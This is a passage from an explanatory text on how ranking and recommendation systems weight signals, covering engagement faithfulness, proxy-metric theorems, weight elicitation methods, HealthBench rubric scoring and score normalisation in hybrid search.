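Weighting by faithfulness alone gives the largest lead but nearly twice as many mistakes as the best weights (4.3% versus 2.3%). Equal weights do almost as well as the best ones, so a rough estimate of the variances would be enough in this case.

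The formula assumes that errors in different predictions are independent. If one model predicts both clicks and likes from the same data, its errors may well be correlated, in which case the second signal adds less than the formula implies. The formula also strictly applies to only two items. In simulations with more items, it matched the best weights when all the valued items had the same average predictions, but missed them by a clear margin when those averages varied, as they would in a real feed.

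An operator has to estimate the formula's inputs. Milli and colleagues suggest asking users in a survey whether they valued particular items, then subtracting the probability of a behaviour on items they didn't value from its probability on items they did. Their printed equation divides the number of times the behaviour occurred in each group by the total number of items surveyed, which gives the right proportions only if the survey contains equal numbers of valued and unvalued items. Suppose users valued 800 of 1,000 items and commented on 80 of them, and commented on 40 of the other 200. They commented on 10% of the items they valued and 20% of those they didn't, so the faithfulness of a comment is −0.10. The printed equation gives 0.08 − 0.04 = +0.04, so using it would reward comments.

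It also matters whose value the survey measures. Facebook ran experiments to set its points for meaningful social interactions, but according to a leaked document quoted by Milli and colleagues, the basic weights reflected an interaction's value to the person who had posted the content. How much that person enjoys receiving a comment can be a poor guide to what readers want to see.

Estimating noise is more routine. The operator retrains the prediction model on repeated random samples of its data and records how much each prediction changes. Resistance to manipulation is the hardest of the three to measure, because producers take time to adapt and to share tricks. Milli and colleagues recommend interviewing producers.

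### When producers respond to the weights

In the full model, both producers can put effort into raising the user's chance of clicking or liking. They divide that effort in proportion to each behaviour's weight divided by the cost of manipulating it. If likes cost four times as much to manipulate as clicks, then under the 2 : 1 weights above, producers put eight times as much effort into clicks as into likes.

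This doesn't change the best weights for users. Effort is equally hard for both producers and the reward for coming first is the same, so they make the same effort and it cancels out. Only the producers lose, because each has to work to keep up with the other. Weights chosen to benefit producers would favour behaviours that are hard to fake. Producers waste little effort when noise makes the ranking almost random, because effort rarely decides the result, or when the ranking is very precise, because slightly more effort won't close the gap between them.

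The result for users depends heavily on the producers behaving alike. If only the worse producer writes misleading headlines, raising its predicted click rate by 0.2, then at weights of 2 : 1 the better item's lead falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and it ranks first only 84% of the time. Real producers do differ in this way. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Their main tactic was to repost copied material that had already drawn high engagement, which takes much less work than writing something new. An operator serving users should therefore still care about manipulation, whatever the symmetrical model implies.

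Penalties for manipulation can reduce the reach of helpful posts. Facebook demotes "engagement bait", posts that openly ask for likes or comments. *How to Avoid Lower Priority for Smoking Cessation Support Content on Facebook* tested the effect on posts meant to help people quit smoking. Those that asked for likes or comments reached significantly fewer of the page's own followers, so Facebook had made no exception for health support.

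### The test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tried their formula on a dataset of about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook, which included six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger). They assumed that a "love" meant the user valued the link, and measured each reaction's faithfulness by how strongly it was associated with loves. They then estimated weights from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links, keeping only those with at least 100,000 views.

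They compared three sets of weights: faithfulness divided by variance, faithfulness alone, and Facebook's own, which counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a like. Dividing faithfulness by variance produced the most user value. It also put less of what fact-checkers judged to be misinformation near the top, and more links from sites that experts rated highly, although the weights were not based on either the fact-checks or the expert ratings. It favoured love and wow, while faithfulness alone favoured love and like.

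This supports the advice to take noise into account, but it is weaker evidence on whether users would be better off. The researchers defined value by the love reaction and never asked anyone about the links. Nobody used the resulting feeds, and producers had no chance to adapt. Facebook had also added random noise to the counts to protect privacy, more to likes than to the other reactions, which may have lowered the weight on likes for a reason that wouldn't affect Facebook itself. The fall in misinformation is more persuasive because it comes from a separate measure.

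### Ranking by what people say they want

If reflective judgement is the standard for a good measure, an operator could rank by it directly. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* explored the effects of doing so. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users let a browser extension collect the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline and the ten newest from accounts they followed. They then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

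The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users preferred the algorithm's selection overall by only 0.06, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18.

The researchers then built a third timeline for each user. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. The tweets in these timelines expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the engagement-ranked ones. They were also less partisan and hostile, and users felt happier after reading them.

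The timelines were less partisan almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. They were less hostile because they contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side; attacks on opponents stayed about as common as before. People's feelings about either side after reading did not differ significantly between the two timelines. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, they greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more from their own side.

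The experiment makes ranking by stated preference look easier than it would be. The researchers had a real answer for every tweet, whereas a platform would have to predict nearly all of them, perhaps with the correlation of 0.2 that one platform reported. The pool of tweets was also tiny. Ranking by engagement had selected about half of them, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gives some reason to think the narrowing isn't inevitable. Young adults in the study built their own news feeds, which resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random feeds did. Their exposure to opposing views stayed at a similar level. However, about 30% of the interviewees were political independents, who have less of a side to favour.

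### Values left out of the score

Some values will have no measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that AI designers can't routinely write down everything they want, much as lawyers can't write a contract that covers every eventuality. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when such an omission does harm.

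In their model, people care about several attributes and always prefer more of each. The attributes draw on the same limited resource, such as users' attention, so beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases. The system's score covers only some of the attributes, and the system keeps raising that score as far as it can.

The first theorem is that if the system settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it, use the freed resource to increase a scored attribute, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled. This is true for any positive weights on the scored attributes, so adjusting those weights does not protect the omitted ones.

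Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose the score covers only revenue and engagement quality, which both start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total value of 16. If the system reduces diversity and well-being evenly to raise the score, the total rises at first and reaches 20 when all four are at 5. The score can still go up, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 and the others are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start, though the score has risen from 2 to about 14.1.

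The researchers prove in a second theorem that total value eventually falls below any given level if two further conditions hold. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough, and pushing any trade-off far enough must eventually do more harm than good. The researchers say their feed example meets these conditions, but strictly it does not. The limit is on squares, so pushing well-being below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it, and the loss stops at 14.1.

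The theorems don't apply in several cases that matter to someone designing a ranking. If an omitted attribute can't fall far, the damage is limited. If the system always gains something equally valuable for each unit of the attribute it gives up, there need be no loss. An operator can also hold the omitted attributes at their present levels. Any rise in the score is then a real gain, as long as the score correctly values the attributes it includes. Holding attributes fixed works for diversity, which a system can count, but hardly for values that nobody has thought of.

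Changing the score as conditions change can also help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the operator can keep improving the outcome by always scoring the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, provided the system wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for the operator to react. In the example, scoring revenue and engagement quality is right at first, because at a level of 1 a small increase in either uses little attention. Once all four attributes reach 5, the operator should stop, because raising the same score further does harm.

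The model also leaves out the helpful case where improving a scored attribute improves an unscored one too. In the Facebook test, misinformation fell although no weight referred to it. However, that test only reordered existing links, while the theorems concern a system that optimises without limit. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), the conference's summary of its referees' opinions, records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. A ranking that sorts a few thousand posts once is far from unlimited optimisation, but it gets closer as the operator retunes it to the same score year after year and producers learn to supply what it rewards.

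### Signs of a bad measure

Problems with a scoring formula tend to appear first among the items it scores highest. Facebook found that users were more likely to call posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, bad for the world and less likely to call them good for it. An average over all posts could easily have hidden this, so operators should read the items their formula scores highest.

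A second sign is a score that rises while people's own assessments fall. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan suggest comparing how changes to the platform affect engagement and satisfaction in surveys. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. If both rise together, it can rely more on its plentiful behavioural data, at least for the kind of content it tested.

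Operators should also be wary of scoring an attribute that people want only because it leads to something else. Comments may help friends stay close, but few people want comments for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows with a simple mathematical example that scoring such an attribute can keep an agent from ever reaching the real goal. The agent can wait at an intermediate stage or go on to the goal, which brings a large reward followed by a long spell without any. If the score credits the intermediate stage with even a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent scores higher by staying there for good. A feed that gives points for comments similarly risks collecting comments without helping friends stay close.

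Checking a measure against the posts that users saw can mislead. Suppose quality and predicted engagement are unrelated, and the feed shows posts with a high total of the two. A post that is low on one must be high on the other to be shown, so quality and predicted engagement will seem to conflict among the posts shown, entirely because of how those posts were selected. Cunningham and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such data. An operator can avoid the problem by rating a random sample of candidate posts before the system ranks them.

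## Turning priorities into numbers

Once the scores exist, someone has to say how much each attribute counts, but few people have numbers ready. A hospital librarian may be sure that reliability matters more than recency without knowing whether it matters twice or six times as much. Elicitation means deriving weights from people's judgements or choices, and different procedures can produce different weights.

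This example uses the four sources about a new treatment that the hospital's search returned: a systematic review, a news report, a preprint and official guidance. Relevance runs from 0, for a page that mentions the treatment in passing, to 1, for a page that answers the question. On the same scale, reliability runs from an anonymous post to the best possible review, and recency from five years old to published today. The table gives invented answers from one librarian under five procedures.

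| What the librarian does | Answers | Reliability | Relevance | Recency | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a slider for each attribute | 100, 75, 50 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 | Guidance |
| Puts the attributes in order | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 | Review |
| Judges the move from worst to best on each | 100, 50, 25 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | Review |
| Compares attributes two at a time | 3, 3, 5 | 0.637 | 0.258 | 0.105 | Review |
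| Chooses between sources | Guidance over review and over news report | 0.425 to 0.514 | 0.3 (fixed) | 0.186 to 0.275 | Guidance |

The three attributes come in the same order every time, but the source at the top changes.

### Sliders and orderings

With sliders, the librarian rates each attribute from 0 to 100, and the system divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings, here 225. This takes seconds, but the ratings tend to be too close together. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people estimated weights that had correct values. The participants gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones, whether they started rating from the bottom or the top.

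People also seldom return to their settings. In the ten-day study of *Compass*, participants refined their preferences 11.50 times on average when the system prompted them as they watched, and 0.14 times when they had to remember to do it themselves.

Putting the attributes in order is easier than rating them. The rank-order centroid is a formula that turns the order into weights. If all we know is that reliability comes first, relevance second and recency third, the librarian's weights could be (1, 0, 0), with everything on reliability, or (1/2, 1/2, 0), or (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Any other set that respects the order is a mixture of these three. The centroid is their average:

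- reliability: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 0.611
- relevance: (0 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 0.278
- recency: (0 + 0 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 0.111

Danielson and Ekenberg (2017), in *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*, tested such formulas by simulation. They drew random sets of "true" weights, kept only their order, converted that order back into weights, and counted how often the new weights picked the same best option as the true ones. With three attributes and fifteen options, the centroid did so 79.1% of the time and equal weights 56.5%.

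That test suited the centroid, because it drew the true weights evenly from all the sets that add up to 1, and the centroid is the average of the sets that fit the order. When the researchers drew each weight separately and then rescaled them, a flatter formula (0.522, 0.304, 0.174) scored 80.6%, compared with 77.9% for the centroid and 65.6% for equal weights. So with three attributes, knowing the order matters much more than picking the right formula. With twelve attributes and twelve options, the formula matters too, since the flatter one scored 81.7% and the centroid 73.4%. These figures apply only if the person has the order right.

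### Swings and trade-offs

In swing weighting, the librarian first imagines a source that is worst on every attribute, such as an anonymous, five-year-old post that barely mentions the treatment. The librarian then picks the attribute they would most want to move from worst to best, for example reliability, and gives that change 100 points. Moving relevance from worst to best would be half as valuable, so it gets 50 points, and moving recency would be a quarter as valuable, so it gets 25. Dividing each score by the total of 175 gives weights of 0.571 for reliability, 0.286 for relevance and 0.143 for recency.

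The trade-off procedure uses comparisons instead of points. The librarian compares two imaginary sources. The first is as relevant as possible and the worst on everything else. The second is the worst on relevance and recency, and the librarian raises its reliability until the two sources seem equally good. If that happens halfway up the reliability scale, relevance is worth half as much as reliability, assuming that every step up the scale has the same value. If a similar comparison between recency and reliability comes out equal a quarter of the way up, the weights are the same as those from the swings. The librarian never has to put a number on importance, but does have to judge odd sources, such as a perfectly relevant anonymous post from five years ago.

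People also tend to stop adjusting too early. If the librarian starts at the bottom of the reliability scale and stops at 0.4 and 0.2 instead of 0.5 and 0.25, reliability's weight rises from 0.571 to 0.625. Sun and colleagues tested 336 people for this bias, using a choice of apartments described by three attributes. The weights depended significantly on which attribute people had to adjust. Comparing against both the most and the least important attribute reduced the bias but required more questions.

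### Comparing attributes in pairs

The best-known method of pairwise comparison is the analytic hierarchy process. *Subjective weights*, part of the documentation for the pymcdm software library, describes the steps. For each pair of attributes, an expert rates how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equal) through 3 (moderately more) and 5 (strongly) to 9 (extremely). The librarian in the table rates reliability 3 against relevance, relevance 3 against recency, and reliability 5 against recency.

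Each attribute's weight comes from the geometric mean of its three comparison ratios. The ratio is 1 when an attribute is compared with itself, and the less important attribute in a pair gets the inverse of the ratio. For reliability, the mean is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5, or 2.47. For relevance, it is the cube root of 1/3 × 1 × 3, or 1, and for recency, the cube root of 1/5 × 1/3 × 1, or 0.41. Dividing each mean by the sum of all three gives weights of 0.637, 0.258 and 0.105.

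The librarian's answers aren't quite consistent, because 3 times 3 implies 9 for reliability against recency and the librarian said 5. To measure the inconsistency, the method multiplies each attribute's comparisons by the corresponding weights, adds the products, and divides the sum by the attribute's own weight. If the answers were perfectly consistent, every result would equal the number of attributes, 3. Here the results average 3.039. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 2, one less than the number of attributes, gives an index of 0.019. Dividing that by the average index for random answers, commonly put at 0.58 for three attributes, gives a consistency ratio of 0.03, which passes because it is below 0.1.

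An expert who prefers reliability to relevance, relevance to recency and recency to reliability, each by a factor of 3, gets equal weights and a consistency ratio of about 1.15. The weights look like a considered judgement that the three criteria matter equally, and only the ratio shows that the answers are circular.

The check can't detect answers that are consistently wrong. The work also grows quickly, from three comparisons for three attributes to 171 for nineteen.

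### Inferring weights from choices

People can also simply choose between sources. Suppose the librarian prefers the official guidance to the systematic review. The guidance scores 0.3 higher on recency, 0.1 lower on relevance and 0.05 lower on reliability. For the guidance to score higher overall, 0.3 times the recency weight must exceed 0.1 times the relevance weight plus 0.05 times the reliability weight. If the relevance weight stays at 0.3, the reliability weight must be below 0.514. If the librarian also prefers the guidance to the news report, the reliability weight must be above 0.425, so two quick choices narrow it to a range about 0.09 wide.

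People make inconsistent choices, so analysts usually collect many of them and fit the weights that best predict them. Choices between prepared examples are better evidence of people's priorities than clicks, which also depend on impulse and a source's position in the list. But no fitting method can separate attributes that always occur together. If every reliable source in the examples is also old, a preference for reliable sources looks the same as a preference for old ones.

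### Why a ratio needs a range

"Reliability matters twice as much as recency" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much reliability and how much recency are being compared. If the recency scale runs from five years old to today, being five years older lowers a source's score as much as losing half the reliability scale. If it runs from one week old to today, being one week older lowers the score by that much. The weights are 2 to 1 in both systems, but the second penalises age about 260 times as heavily.

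A criterion's swing points should therefore shrink in proportion to its range. If the recency scale covered one year instead of five, its 25 swing points should fall to 5, which would lower its weight from 0.143 to 0.032. A librarian who kept the 25 points would make each year of recency count five times as much against reliability as before.

Experiments have found for decades that people often don't adjust their weights enough when the range of values changes. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected eight sets of results. In a 1976 experiment, students judged other students from two exam marks, and the weights they gave the exams didn't change when the range of marks did. Several of the later studies used an index that is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust fully, and two of them found an average of 0.34. In a study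 of apartment hunting, people did change their weights with the range of rents, but the study didn't measure whether they changed them enough.

The procedure makes a large difference. Fischer compared three procedures in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 when people stated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-offs. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found a smaller bias with a regression procedure, which fits weights to people's judgements, than with direct ratios, though people still adjusted too little. Pairwise comparison has the same weakness, and *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* warns that setting pairwise weights separately from the scoring scales might make the final ranking arbitrary.

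Monat uses three cars, priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, to show what can go wrong when weights ignore the range of each attribute. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. If the worst car on each attribute scores 0 and the best scores 10, a $200 difference in price covers the full scale. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, beats neither rival on anything else, but it wins with 7.0 to the Saturn's 4.1 and the Accord's 3.0. (Monat misprints the Accord's score as 0.3, which doesn't affect the order.) With weights fully corrected for the ranges, the Accord wins easily, scoring 8.2 against 2.4 and 1.8 for the other two. With the partial correction that swing weighting achieved in Fischer's experiments, the Cavalier still narrowly beats the Accord, 5.07 to 4.94. Monat designed the example to produce the wrong choice, and accepts that adjusting the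 weights too little often leaves the decision unchanged.

This problem constantly arises in ranking systems that rescale each batch of candidates, as *Generative Agents* does. A ten-minute difference in recency might span the whole scale in one request and a month's difference might span it in the next, even though the weight is the same. Monat's solution is to fix the ends of each scale in advance, based on the decision-maker's experience, and then use ordinary importance weights.

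Fixing the ends of each scale is right, but the people setting the weights still need to know what those ends are. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found that weights based on a range people supplied by intuition were no better than others. An operator should show people the fixed ends and ask for swing weights between them. Monat objects that this corrects for the range twice, but that happens only if people judge the swing among the current candidates instead of between the fixed ends used for scoring.

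### Nineteen sliders for human values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran one of the fullest tests of direct weights on real feeds. They took their attributes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges 19 values in a circle so that neighbours, such as caring and equality, share motives, while opposites, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

GPT-4o labelled every post for all 19 values, from 0 (doesn't support the value) to 6 (strongly reflects it). The researchers checked the labels on about 4,500 posts that at least four people had rated. The model's labels differed from the average human rating by a mean of 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a single human rater against the average of the others. The model did worse than a person on three values (novelty, pleasure and achievement), by at most 0.21 points. So the model is about as good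 as one human rater, but an error of nearly a point is large when most posts score 0 on any given value.

Users weight each value from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a post's score is the weighted sum of its labels. Suppose someone sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1. A post labelled 5 for caring and 2 for achievement scores 5 + 1 = 6. A post labelled 6 for achievement and 4 for power scores 3 − 4 = −1, so it ranks lower.

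In the first experiment, the side-by-side test against X's own order, the weights came from a 57-question survey, with one of the person's top values set to 1 and the rest to 0. The 141 American participants picked the right feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right in 89.7% of trials for caring, 62.0% for independent action, and 47.1% for avoiding upsetting others. The last result is no better than chance, though only 17 people had that value tested.

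In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Beyond that, moving more sliders made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that it is harder to keep several values in mind at once. Adding up many values may also favour posts that express a little of each, which would be harder to spot.

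People found it hard to recognize their own feed partly because they were comparing it with X's. In a smaller repeat, 37 people with all 19 sliders distinguished their feed from a random shuffle with 69.4% accuracy, compared with 61.0% in the main experiment. X's ranking may already reflect a little of what its users value. Even so, 61.5% is a modest result for people who had set the weights minutes earlier.

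Slider settings were also an imperfect guide to values. Among the 47 people who had all 19 sliders, the average correlation between settings and survey answers was 0.39. It was positive for nearly everyone, but a correlation that size leaves most of the variation in settings unexplained. Interviews with 13 other people suggest that this may be because people set the sliders by what they expect the feed to do. One turned up achievement to get more posts about AI. Another cared about nature but turned it down, expecting people on X to amplify the worst of any discussion about it. The sliders gave no ranges to help people predict a setting's effect. Novelty and pleasure were the most common values in the posts, so a given setting for either affects more posts than the same setting for a rarer value.

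### Experts who set points for answers

Experts can also weight the criteria for judging an answer. The largest public example is probably HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how language models handle health questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, typically about 11 for each. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose.

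A patient with haemophilia who keeps bleeding despite treatment shows how the points work. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, list four criteria for this case:

- telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two: +10
- failing to direct the user to emergency help: −10
- mentioning fluids to support blood pressure: +7
- giving a specific dose of clotting factor: +8

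The score is the total of the points that apply, divided by the sum of the positive ones, 25. An answer that covers fluids and dose but never mentions emergency help gets 7 + 8 − 10 = 5, or 20%. One that contains only the advice to call for help at once gets 40%. Omitting that advice lowers the total by 20 points, twice the weight of either criterion, because the physicians both reward the advice and penalise its absence.

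Scoring rules outside the list also affect how much a penalty counts. An answer that mentions only fluids scores 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, or −12%. Ravichandran and colleagues raise such a score to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), following OpenAI's protocol, keeps it negative and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1. If the model's other answer scores 80%, its average is 40% under the first rule and 34% under the second. Each conversation also counts equally in the average, so ten points count four times as much in a conversation with 25 points available as in one with 100.

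Dropping the points and counting every criterion equally would be worse. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) compares two answers about the capital of France. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores higher than the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

It is harder to say whether the physicians assigned the right points. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a competing test, argues that people set them without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another. Physicians don't always agree even on whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found a split in 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two graders. Deciding how many points a criterion is worth takes a further judgement.

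Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, offer a way to check weights. They had a panel of five personas, simulated by a language model, mark each criterion as essential or not, then compared those votes with the experts' weights in scoring guides for office and computing tasks. In 10 of the 48 guides they could test, the weights tended to give more points to less essential criteria. On average across all 60 guides, an answer could fail one essential criterion and still keep up to 95% of the score. Because the panel was simulated, the experts may have been right where the two disagreed. An operator could run the same check with real colleagues.

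The division of points matters a great deal when a system does much better on some criteria than on others. Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, on HealthBench questions. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the points overall, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. The same answers would have scored considerably higher overall if the physicians had put more of their points on accuracy and fewer on completeness.

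### When people can give only ranges or an order

Some people will refuse to name an exact weight but will accept limits on it. The librarian might say that reliability deserves between 0.4 and 0.6, relevance between 0.2 and 0.4, and recency between 0.1 and 0.3. *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty* (López-García, Criado and Such, 2026) builds on methods that use such limits. These methods search every set of weights that stays within the limits and adds up to 1, and find each option's lowest and highest total.

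| Source | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Official guidance | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| News report | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Preprint | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The preprint's highest possible total is below the guidance's lowest, so the preprint can't rank first. It also can't rank above the news report. Their ranges overlap, but the news report's total is higher under every allowed set of weights. An operator should therefore compare two sources under the same weights before treating their order as undecided.

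Knowing only the order of the priorities works the same way but leaves wider ranges. If the librarian says only that reliability comes first, relevance second and recency third, the review's total can be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.95. The rank-order centroid gives a single total within that range, 0.81.

López-García and colleagues present their approach as a way to remove the bias of arbitrary fixed weights. It removes some of that bias, but the limits are judgements too, and a system that has to produce one list still needs a rule for combining each document's two totals. Averaging them puts the guidance ahead of the review by 0.750 to 0.745, a difference too small to mean much. Ranking by the lower total, which is a more cautious rule, also puts the guidance first.

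The ranges are more useful for deciding what to ask next. In this example, the librarian first has to choose only between the review and the guidance. If the librarian picks the review, it ranks first under every permitted set of weights consistent with that choice. If the librarian picks the guidance, only the news report can still outrank it, and one more choice settles which of the two comes first.

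## Combining the scores: sums, products and minimum requirements

The librarian's weights are meant for a system that adds the scores. Under addition, a source can make up for poor reliability by being newer or more relevant. Choosing weights doesn't settle whether it should be able to, which is a separate value judgement. A system can instead multiply the scores, reject any source that falls below a minimum, or rank by one attribute and use the others only to break ties. Whichever rule it uses, it usually has to put the scores on a common scale first, and that step can also change which source ranks first.

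### Putting scores on one scale

Keyword scores have no upper limit, closeness of meaning usually falls between 0 and 1, and age is measured in hours or years. Engineers make these scores comparable in three main ways. They can use a fixed scale, which has the same end points for every request. *AURA*, for example, divides an importance rating by 10, so a memory rated 8 always scores 0.8. They can scale the scores to the current pool of candidates, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Or they can discard the scores and keep only each candidate's rank.

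The search database Weaviate offers the last two. Its *Hybrid search* compares them on five documents, with equal weights on keywords and meaning. The table adds a column showing the results without document 3, which is the worst on both attributes.

| Document | Keyword score | Meaning score | Total, scaled to the pool | Same, without document 3 | Total from ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 0.596 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.01626 |
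| 1 | 5.0 | 0.594 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01627 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.600 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.01640 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.00 | – | 0.01563 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.01613 |

Using ranks puts document 2 first. Scaling the scores to the pool puts document 1 first, which Weaviate considers the better answer because document 1 is far ahead on keywords and almost level with the leaders on meaning. Ranks don't preserve the size of these gaps, so document 1 drops three places for being only 0.006 behind on meaning.

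However, document 1 wins only because document 3, which nobody would want to read, is in the pool. With document 3 included, the meaning scale runs from 0.009 to 0.600, so the 0.006 gap between documents 1 and 2 hardly counts. Without document 3, the scale runs from 0.594 to 0.600, so the same gap covers the whole scale and document 2 wins easily.

Ranks avoid this problem here, since document 3 is last on both lists and removing it doesn't change the other documents' ranks. But ranks still depend on which documents are in the pool. If document 4 were missing, documents 1 and 2 would tie for first place.

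### How a new candidate reverses an order

The reversal is easier to follow with round numbers. Candidates P, Q and R have raw scores of (10, 4), (6, 8) and (0, 0) on two attributes. Scaling to the pool divides the first score by 10 and the second by 8. With equal weights, P gets (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75 and Q gets (0.6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.80, so Q leads.

Now a fourth candidate, S, arrives with (0, 16), so the system divides every second score by 16 instead of 8. P gets (1 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.625, Q gets (0.6 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.55, and S gets 0.5. P now leads Q, although their original scores haven't changed and S comes third.

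P scores four points higher than Q on the first attribute and four points lower on the second. Before S was added, a point on the second attribute was worth 1.25 points on the first. Afterwards, it was worth 0.625 points. Adding S therefore halved the second attribute's weight relative to the first, even though nobody changed the settings. Someone who can add documents to a collection could do this on purpose.

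Weaviate has run into a version of this problem. According to its *Search operators*, when scores are scaled to the pool, results can be "very sensitive" to how many the user requests, because a shorter list has a different lowest score. The software therefore fetches 100 results however many the user requests, then trims the list. This stops the length of the list from affecting the order, but the order still depends on what else is in the collection.

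OpenSearch, an open-source search engine, lets the operator fix the top of the scale and count every score above it as 1. With the top of the second scale fixed at 16, P would rank above Q both before and after S was added. OpenSearch also offers a method based on each score's distance from the average. This method gives every document below the average the same score, so, as OpenSearch warns, their order on that attribute is lost.

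The reversals are another reason to use fixed scales for attributes with natural end points, such as reliability. Keyword scores have no natural end points, but an operator can at least set a high upper bound for them and check how often documents exceed it.

### One set of scores under four rules

The newsroom's weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.2 for reliability and 0.5 for recency. A fifth source, an anonymous rumour posted a minute ago, might score 0.9 for relevance, 0.05 for reliability and 1.0 for recency.

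| Source | Weighted sum | Weighted product | Minimum of 0.6 on reliability, then sum | Reliability first, the rest break ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, news report | 0.84 (1st) | 0.81 (1st) | rejected | 3rd |
| C, preprint | 0.80 (2nd) | 0.77 (2nd) | rejected | 4th |
| Rumour | 0.78 (3rd) | 0.53 (4th) | rejected | 5th |
| D, official guidance | 0.66 (4th) | 0.65 (3rd) | 0.66 (1st) | 2nd |
| A, systematic review | 0.55 (5th) | 0.49 (5th) | 0.55 (2nd) | 1st |

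The product raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Multiplying each score by its weight instead would not affect the ranking, because it would change every source's product by the same factor.

Under the sum, the rumour ranks above the official guidance because its recency outweighs its lack of reliability. The product swaps those two but otherwise keeps the sum's order. The minimum requirement leaves only the guidance and the review, which removes all three of the newsroom's favourites. Strict priority puts the review first, although it's the oldest source and the newsroom cares most about recency. Every column uses the same scores, and every rule that uses weights uses the same ones.

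### Sums and agent memory

A weighted sum trades one criterion against another at the same rate across the whole scale, so a drop in reliability from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers a source's total score by as much as a drop from 0.1 to 0.

The formula in *Generative Agents* is a sum of this kind, with equal weights on recency, importance and relevance. A memory's recency score shrinks by 0.5% for each hour of game time since the agent last retrieved it, so it halves in about 138 hours. A language model rates each new memory's importance from 1 to 10. It gave "cleaning up the room" a 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" an 8. The system scales all three scores across the pool of memories before adding them.

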